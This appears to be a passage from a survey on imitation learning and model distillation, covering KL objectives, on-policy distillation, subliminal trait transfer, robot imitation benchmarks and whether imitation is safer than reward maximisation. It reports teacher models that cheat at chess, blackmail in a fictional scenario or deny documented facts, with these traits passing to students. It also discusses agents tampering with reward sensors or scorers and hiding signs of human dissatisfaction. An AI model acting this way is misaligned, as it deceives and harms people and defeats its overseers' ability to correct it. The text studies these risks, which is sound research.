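| Student that picks a side | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The forward KL favours the first student, even though it walks into the person in 30% of runs. It weights each action by how often the teacher takes it, so it heavily penalises a student that almost never goes right. The reverse KL favours the second student because it weights each action by how often the student takes it. *Muted Distillation* (2026) says that this penalises the student for "placing mass where the teacher does not" but not for dropping options that the teacher would use. A student trained with the reverse KL tends to give less varied answers.

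The reverse KL is also a poor way to teach something entirely new, because only the tokens the student writes get a score. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a company's internal documents. A model that has never read them will almost never produce the right answer to a question about them by itself, so it needs to train on the text first.

The teacher's scores measure how plausible each token is after the preceding text, not whether the answer is right. In one example, the student was asked how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan. The answer is zero because they melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the misleading steps, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed naturally from the working. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore recommends checking how reliable the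 teacher's scores are on the student's own text, which may contain mistakes that the teacher would never make.

### Cost and accuracy

The 2025 "Qwen3 Technical Report" compared two ways to improve a small model already trained on a teacher's answers. AIME'24 is a competition mathematics exam, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
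|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answers only | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better at a tenth of the cost, though it needs a good teacher that somebody has already paid to train.

Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result with a model of 8 billion weights. Training on 400,000 answers from a stronger model brought it to 60% on AIME'24, and on-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts then raised it to 70%. The lab estimated that reaching 70% by copying alone would take 2 million answers and 9 times as much computation, or 30 times if generating the answers is included. Nobody ran that comparison, so the estimate relies on extending a trend line, and the saving would be even larger if the trend flattened.

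The method can also change how a model reasons without making it more accurate. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a July 2026 experiment in which a student whose only reward was its teacher's scores adopted the teacher's shorter reasoning without changing its own level of performance.

### Style and ability

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues warned in 2023 that student models could pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. This is to be expected because every answer contains the teacher's tone and layout, so the student practises them thousands of times, while a particular fact may appear only once. Anyone who judges the student by how its answers read will then overrate it.

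Distillation has since produced real gains in reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab reports that models with 7 and 14 billion weights scored 55.5% and 69.7% on AIME'24 after training on 800,000 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A later student with 8 billion weights, trained on answers from a newer version of R1, scored 86%. The exam is graded only on the final number, so a confident tone doesn't help. The teacher's answers included its working, so the students could practise a method as well as a writing style.

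Ability in one area may still not extend to another. Raschka's *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* discusses a 2026 model with only 3 billion weights that scores 94.3 on that year's AIME but 70.2 on GPQA-Diamond, where several larger models score above 80. We would expect this gap if small students learn methods more easily than facts. But the developers combined distillation with reinforcement learning and did not test every stage separately, so the model is weak evidence about distillation.

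### When the teacher sees more than the student

A capable student can also fail because the teacher's actions depend on something the student can't see. Song and colleagues trained students to imitate, from camera images, experts that could see the full state of the environment. As motor noise increased, these students fell behind those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Giving the imitators more past images didn't help, although it sometimes helped the reinforcement learners. Without the noise, students trained with DAgger did best on all three tasks and learned faster than those trained by reinforcement learning. Students trained by behaviour cloning kept up only on the easiest task, the two-legged walker.

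Their theory explains the effect of noise using a sensor that gives misleading readings in a small fraction of steps. If the robot moves predictably, the student can work out the robot's position from earlier readings, so a bad reading does little harm after the first few steps. If every step moves the robot somewhere at random, earlier readings are useless, so a longer memory doesn't help, and in the worst case each bad reading leads to a wrong action.

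How well a student learns depends most on whether it can predict the teacher's actions from its own observations. Song and colleagues measured this predictability for the experts trained with extra motor noise, which had sometimes been better teachers. Some of these experts took actions that were easier to predict, and on the humanoid their students walked substantially better.

A language model that consults a document while answering has the same kind of advantage over its student as a human writer who looks up a date.

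### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A student model can acquire a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, an effect that Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with several training methods. They instructed a model to love cats and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 25,800 of the remaining examples, without the instruction. The student named the cat as its favourite animal in 3% of answers when they trained all its weights, and in 87% when they trained only the smallest low-rank adapter.

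A short calculation shows why sharing a starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights equal the student's plus a small change Δ, and let g be the gradient of one of the student's outputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's output then exceeds the student's by about g · Δ. A training step that reduces this gap moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of (g · Δ)g. The dot product of this step with Δ is proportional to (g · Δ)², which is never negative, so a small step of imitation on any input, including a list of numbers, can't move the student away from the teacher in the direction of Δ. An instruction to love cats changes no weights, but some researchers think it acts like a similar small shift inside the network.

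Researchers disagree about when the effect occurs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with medium-sized adapters. Feng and colleagues traced that pattern to using the same learning rate for every size. When they tuned the rate for each size, the smallest adapters transferred the preference most strongly. Training all the weights also transferred it strongly, but only with far more data (500,000 examples). Penalties on large weight changes, which a developer might add as a precaution, made the transfer stronger.

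Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9%.

Using a teacher from another model family gives some protection against inheriting the teacher's biases. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on numbers from unbiased models. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in starting weights and training data order, 19% did so, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

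That protection was much less reliable in on-policy distillation, where a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The student writes the training text, so there is no teacher text to filter, and the preference passes through the teacher's probabilities. Leaving animal names out of the loss greatly reduced the transfer but did not end it when both models had the same base.

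### More serious traits

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether more complicated traits can pass between copies of the same model.

| Teacher's trait | Student's training data | Comparison | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters accurately | ordinary answers | 27.3% before training | 59.8% |
| Replies in French if the prompt has a female name | lists of numbers | 0% with male names | 23.5% |
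| Cheats at chess | lists of numbers | 10.9% before training | 58.3% |

The students fell short of their teachers, and the results were sensitive to the set-up. In a fourth task, the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, while one trained on the teacher's sampled words explained none. Giving a student access to the teacher's probabilities can therefore transfer more unwanted properties as well as more useful ones.

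A student model can also pick up traits from the ordinary answers of a teacher in a different model family, and Conmy found that removing the obviously related answers may not prevent this. In the first test, the teacher blackmailed someone in nearly every run of a fictional office scenario. In the second, the teacher often denied documented facts that are politically sensitive in China.

| Student's behaviour | Before training | Related topics removed | Cleaner model's answers on those topics |
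|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 4.7% | 26.2% | 8.7% |
| Denying documented facts | about 1% | about 35% | about 5% |

Deleting the 844 role-play prompts related to blackmail made no difference. For the sensitive facts, a classifier flagged only 4 of the 20,000 answers, so there was almost nothing to delete. Conmy instead added 660 new prompts on these subjects, answered by a more honest model. The remaining answers may contain faint hints that filters miss, but the cause is still unclear. The blackmail didn't transfer to another, smaller student, so finding no bad behavior in one student doesn't show that its teacher is safe.

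### Before using a teacher's data

The developer should test the teacher itself first, because a teacher that behaves harmfully may still produce data that looks harmless. The developer should also find out what instructions, documents and tools the teacher had when it answered. If an answer depends on something the student won't have, the developer can give the student the same information or leave the answer out of the training data.

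The next step is a trial run with the same adapter size, amount of data and penalties as the real run, because Feng and colleagues found that the same data can be harmless under one set of choices and not under another. The trial needs a control student trained on the same prompts with answers from a model that lacks the trait. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a student of a biased teacher chose the target animal in 40.4% of cases, but the control student chose it in 30.5%. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that data from another model family can shift a student's preferences considerably even when nobody has altered the teacher.

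Testers should vary the system prompt and include everyday questions as well as direct ones. When asked for their favourite animal in one word, many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen", the model's name, but they mentioned the animal they had been trained to like when answering unrelated questions. Testers should measure ability separately, using questions with checkable answers, including some on subjects that the training data doesn't cover. For on-policy distillation, it also helps to compare the teacher's scores for the student's right and wrong answers. If the wrong ones score just as well, the teacher isn't a reliable guide for that student. If an unwanted trait appears, Conmy's results suggest replacing the teacher's answers on related prompts with a cleaner model's, then training and testing again.

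## Performing beyond the demonstrations

A stronger demonstrator raises the level of performance that an imitation-trained policy can reach, but doesn't help in situations that nobody demonstrated. Nor can a developer who already has the best demonstrator available find a stronger one to train a policy that outperforms it.

### Scenes that differ from the demonstration

Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, measured how well robots cope with unfamiliar scenes. A robot receives a video of a person doing a task and has to achieve the same purpose with the objects in front of it. If the person makes tea with a tea bag, the robot may face any of four scenes:

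1. The same objects are in the same places, so the robot can repeat the movement.
2. The tea bag is somewhere else, so the robot needs a different movement.
3. There are loose tea leaves instead of a tea bag.
4. There is no tea, only matcha powder, which the robot has to mix instead of steep.

Nobody tells the robot which kind of scene it is in. For training, Zhou and colleagues collected more than 20,000 pairs of human videos and robot runs, covering over 50 tasks in places such as homes, restaurants and hospitals. They trained nine models in fifteen versions. Some versions process the video directly, while the vision-language-action models receive a detailed written description of it.

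The table shows success rates in per cent for five new tasks on a real two-armed robot, after fine-tuning with ten paired demonstrations of each task. Volunteers judged the runs from video.

| Model | Same scene | Objects moved | Same kind of object | Different kind of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSkill | 53 | 57 | 56 | 29 |
| π0.5 | 44 | 35 | 37 | 28 |
| ACT | 37 | 37 | 33 | 33 |
| Diffusion Policy | 33 | 37 | 29 | 25 |
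| Average | 42 | 42 | 39 | 29 |

The average hardly changes until the robot has to use a different kind of object. About two thirds of the drop at that step comes from XSkill, which learns short skills shared by people and robots. Each model's figure covers 75 runs, so XSkill's drop is too large to be chance, but the other models lost little or nothing. In simulation, objects of the same kind were the hardest case after fine-tuning, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to how they built the simulated scenes. Each task also has only one substitution per level, so a few awkward choices of object could affect the result.

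Without fine-tuning, the models mostly failed at new tasks. In simulation, the best of the fifteen versions succeeded in 13% of runs and the rest in 10% or fewer, although the new tasks were simpler than the familiar ones. The next table shows success rates in simulation for five of the models.

| Model | Familiar tasks | New tasks, no fine-tuning | Ten demonstrations only | Paired training, then ten demonstrations |
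|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 81 | 2 | 76 | 84 |
| XSkill | 79 | 10 | 35 | 73 |
| π0.5 | 73 | 9 | 80 | 85 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 51 | 3 | 21 | 67 |
| RDT-1B | 43 | 7 | 35 | 21 |

Ten demonstrations helped greatly, but the benefit of the earlier paired training varied by model. Most of ACT's improvement came from the ten demonstrations alone. XSkill and GR00T-N1.6 gained much more from the paired training, while RDT-1B did worse with it.

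On the real robot, XSkill succeeded in 29% of runs on new tasks without fine-tuning. Its success rate rose from 24% to 33% as the number of training tasks grew from 15 to 45. The other two models that processed the video also improved, but π0.5, which received only the description, stayed at about 4%. Poor descriptions probably weren't the reason, because replacing them with purely human-written ones made almost no difference on familiar tasks in simulation.

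A robot that had inferred the goal "the cup is full" would have a reason to use a tap when the teapot is missing, but it would still need to know how to work the tap.

### Averaging out other people's mistakes

Even in familiar situations, a model that chooses each action as often as its several demonstrators do earns the average of their rewards, so it can't beat the best of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Transcendence* for demonstrators who all face the same situations. They also showed that a model can do better than every demonstrator if it favours the most common actions.

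Suppose three people each drive the robot through the same three corridors, and each takes the wrong turning in a different one. Each person is right two times out of three. Every corridor has two correct recordings and one wrong one, so a model that samples turnings in these proportions is also right two times out of three, but a model that always takes the most common turning is right every time.

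The temperature, τ, controls this by raising the odds between two actions to the power 1/τ. Odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1 at τ = 0.5 and 1,024 to 1 at τ = 0.1. When τ is close to zero, the choice becomes a majority vote among the demonstrators.

A low temperature can also remove one person's occasional mistakes. With a step cost of 1 and c = 4.20, the demonstrator who takes the long route from A in nine runs out of ten earns −5.22 on average, while a copy that always takes it earns −5.

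Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess by training models with 50 million parameters to predict the text of games from an online chess site. The models received neither the rules nor the players' ratings. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two reached ratings of about 1500 against a chess program, well above any player in their training data, but the third did not outperform the players in its data.

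The low temperature helped mainly in a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, it raised the estimated chance of winning by 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This is what we would expect if weak players usually choose reasonable moves and occasionally blunder, with different players making different blunders.

The third model probably failed because stronger players make fewer individual mistakes to average out. Zhang and colleagues found that higher-rated groups varied less in their moves, at least in positions common enough to compare. If most players make the same mistake, a majority vote repeats it. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

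Always taking the most common action can even make a copy useless. During the opening pauses in Cowling's recordings, for example, the most common action was to stay still.

### Continuing a trend across ranked runs

If someone can say which demonstrations are better than others, a learner can work out what improves from the worse ones to the better ones and go further in the same direction. T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), which Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns a reward from such rankings. If two runs have total rewards R₁ and R₂, the probability that the second is better is

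exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Training adjusts the reward to make the observed rankings more likely, and a new policy then maximises that reward by reinforcement learning.

Suppose three runs of equal length spend 3, 2 and 1 steps beside the person, and a supervisor ranks them from worst to best in that order. With a reward of −2 for each step beside the person, the model gives an 88% probability to the correct order of the first two runs, and also of the last two. The total reward is highest for a run with no steps beside the person, which nobody demonstrated. In Atari games and simulated movement tasks, Brown and colleagues found that policies trained this way often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration.

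D-REX, which the same group introduced later that year, ranks runs without a supervisor. It clones the demonstrations, replaces a growing share of the clone's actions with random ones, and assumes that more randomness makes a run worse. This assumption is reasonable for a skill such as keeping a car on the road, but it can fail if the demonstrators share a bad habit. If they all drive too close to people, random actions may carry the robot further away, and the learned reward may penalize that distance.

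Both methods rely on the inferred reward in places that no demonstration reached, where it is least reliable. In the example, the trend would also favour a robot that never enters a corridor with people in it, unless the reward includes reaching the door.

### Doing the same task faster

A robot can also outperform its demonstrator by doing the same task faster. Running a copied policy at triple speed often fails, because the arm lags behind its commands and the camera images are out of date. If the images arrive a tenth of a second late, a robot taking 20 actions per second acts on a view two actions old, and at 60 actions per second the view is six actions old.

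SAIL (speed adaptation for imitation learning), a 2025 system, compensates for these delays, keeps successive action sequences consistent, and slows down where a task needs precision. If a task has 15 seconds of simple movement and 5 seconds of delicate work, tripling the speed of only the simple part halves the total time. In tests on 12 tasks, SAIL reached up to 4 times the demonstrated speed in simulation and up to 3.2 times on real robots.

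### Practising after imitation

A robot can't learn from any of these methods whether a new action works, but it can find out by trial and error if someone or something can judge the result.

AlphaGo is the best-known early case of a system outperforming the people it learned from. Its first network learned to predict the players' moves in human games and was right 57% of the time. After practising against earlier versions of itself, the network won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only by imitation. The full program, which also searched ahead, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016.

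A year later, AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and used no human games. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Its developers also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught one overtook it in playing strength within a day.

Go suits this approach unusually well because a computer can play millions of games, and the rules determine the result of every move and who wins. A robot making random movements in a real kitchen would probably break something long before it succeeded at a task like making coffee, so developers usually start with a policy copied from demonstrations that already succeeds some of the time.

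Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how the company Physical Intelligence improved a vision-language-action model in this way:

1. Run the robot and have a person label each attempt as a success or a failure. An operator may take over to correct large mistakes.
2. Train a second network to estimate how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as extremely long.
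3. Calculate how much each stretch of actions helped. If 100 steps seemed to remain, and 30 seem to remain after 50 more steps, the robot has saved 20.
4. Label the actions that saved enough steps "positive" and the rest "negative". Human corrections always count as positive.
5. Train the policy on all the actions, with the label as an extra input, then ask it for "positive" actions when it works.

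The last step is still a form of imitation, but the policy can imitate the best parts of many attempts. If it combines the fastest grasp from one attempt with the neatest fold from another, the whole run can be better than any recorded one.

On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, this training more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. Amin and colleagues compared the model with earlier versions and other training methods, so these figures don't show that it outperformed the human operators. Corrections alone would be unlikely to produce these gains, because an operator who steps in to prevent a spill doesn't teach the robot to work faster.

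### Leaving the copy unchanged

Retraining a large model after every round of practice takes a lot of computation and can degrade what it has already learned. In *Beyond Imitation*, Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the policy learned from demonstrations fixed and train only a smaller network that estimates how likely an action sequence is to lead to success. Their method, Q-Planning, draws several dozen action sequences from the policy and scores each with this network. The robot then carries out an average of the sequences, weighted toward those with higher scores.

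The scoring network can learn from failed attempts without the policy imitating them. On a real two-armed robot, each task started with 100 demonstrations, followed by five rounds of 20 attempts.

| Task | Copy alone | With scoring, before practice | After five rounds | Copy retrained on its successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cups | 40% | 65% | 90% | 55% |
| Put a card in a wallet | 25% | 40% | 80% | 30% |

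Part of the gain came from a scoring network trained only on the demonstrations, before the robot had practised, and the rest came from practice. In simulation, ten rounds of practice raised success from 93% to 99% on a set of ten long tasks and from 83.8% to 91.4% on 47 two-armed tasks.

Averaging the suggestions could be dangerous in the corridor example, where the robot can pass a person on either side. Suppose one suggestion is to steer 30° to the left, with a score of 0.9, and another is to steer 30° to the right, with a score of 0.5. The published settings give them weights of about 0.6 and 0.4, so the robot would steer only about 6° to the left and might hit the person. Such conflicts were probably rare in the tests, as Pan and colleagues found them to be in other common robot tasks.

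Q-Planning also can't choose an action that the copy never suggests. If 1% of the copy's suggestions would work, a batch of 64 has a 47% chance of including at least one that does. If only one in 10,000 would work, the chance falls to 0.6%, and practice produces almost no successes to learn from. A person also has to label every real attempt.

### Training without demonstrations of the task

*Cléo* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, December 2026) describes an AI agent that develops robot skills without human demonstrations of the task. The agent builds a simulated environment, generates data in it, trains a policy, and repeats the process to improve the result. The finished policy runs on a real robot, which can react quickly because the slow reasoning happens during development. The tasks include precise handling and coordinating several arms.

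When a program generates the training data, an operator no longer has to record each new task, but people can still build their knowledge into the agent, the simulator and the choice of task. The generated data can also be used in training the same way as demonstrations, with the program as the demonstrator.

Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robotics to develop as language models did, with large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning, in simulation. For the door robot, simulation is also the only acceptable place to begin practising, since it could bump into someone on any failed attempt in a real corridor. But a simulated person may step aside more readily than a real one, and the robot could learn to depend on people moving out of its way.

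### Whether human data limits ability

Silver and Sutton argued in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems need to learn mainly from their own experience. In their view, human data is running out as a source of progress in fields such as mathematics, programming and science. Existing data also doesn't contain theorems or technologies that people haven't yet discovered.

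Silver and Sutton apply the same argument to human judgement. If a person scores an action before anyone has seen its consequences, the system can't discover a better strategy that the person fails to appreciate. They therefore want rewards based on measurable effects, such as exam results for a teaching system or heart rate and sleep for a health assistant. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

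Two of the chess models outperformed every player they had learned from, which weakens the claim that human data limits how well a model can perform. A model can also combine more knowledge than any single person has. Yet the third chess model supports Silver and Sutton's view, since imitation stopped helping once the players' mistakes became too similar. AlphaGo Zero supports it more strongly, but only for a game with fully known rules and an undisputed score.

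A second objection is that these systems learned from human data before they learned from experience. The robots that stacked cups and made espresso could learn from practice because imitation had already taught them to succeed some of the time, and AlphaProof started from human proofs. These cases are much better evidence for using experience after human data than for doing without human data.

### Whether imitating people is safer

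Cohen, Hutter and several co-authors have argued that imitating people is safer than maximising a reward. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a reward may find that the surest way to get it is to interfere with whatever delivers it, such as the sensor or the person who gives the score. A good imitator would rarely do this, because the people it imitates rarely do.

In 2021, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. The imitator keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator what to do. Suppose one model assigns 0.9 to the long route from A and 0.1 to the short one, while another assigns 0.8 and 0.2. The robot then takes the long route with probability 0.8, takes the short one with probability 0.1, and asks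 the demonstrator with probability 0.1.

If the true model is among the plausible ones, the robot never chooses an action without asking for help more often than the demonstrator would choose it. Cohen and colleagues proved that an event that is very unlikely when the demonstrator acts therefore stays unlikely when the robot does, and that the robot asks for help less often over time. Unlike most theory of imitation, their result doesn't assume that the robot can start again after a mistake.

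Ordinary behaviour cloning has no such guarantee. It doesn't request help, and it can drift into situations where it does things no demonstrator would do. Running the cautious imitator exactly on a real robot is impractical because it would need to consider an enormous range of models. Even a perfect imitator is only as safe as the people it copies. A robot can also create more risk than a careful operator by following the same route at three times the speed.

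Developers want systems that outperform people, and imitation alone often won't produce them. A common compromise is to train a policy by imitation, then train it further on a reward while penalising it for moving too far from the imitation policy. With the standard penalty, the further training multiplies the imitation policy's probability for each action by exp(A/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where A is how much better than usual the action seems and β is the strength of the penalty.

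Suppose the copy takes a harmful action once in 1,000 times, and a faulty reward makes that action seem better than the alternatives by 5β. The action's probability rises to 13%, or to 96% if the error is 10β. The penalty therefore protects against small errors in the reward but not large ones. Only actions with a probability of exactly zero stay excluded whatever the reward, and these include any useful actions that the copy never takes.

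In 2024, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell argued that the penalty is especially unreliable for advanced agents. In a new situation, a model's predictions of human behaviour are uncertain, so they give some probability to many strange actions. An agent could seek out such situations and collect reward there while incurring little penalty. They suggest measuring the distance from the cautious imitator instead, because it gives little probability to an action when its models' predictions differ.

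Silver and Sutton accept that agents which act independently for long periods leave people fewer chances to intervene. They reply that an agent learning from experience can notice when people are unhappy and change its behaviour, and that developers can keep adjusting the reward in response to feedback. This works best when the harm is visible and reversible, and gives less protection if the agent learns to hide the signs of dissatisfaction or if the first serious mistake can't be undone.

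A person can easily check whether a robot has stacked cups correctly, and a wrong label does little harm. It is harder to check whether a robot has moved politely through a corridor. If the label for success is "reached the door without touching anyone", a robot that practises for speed could learn to pass one centimetre from people's elbows, even though none of its demonstrators did.
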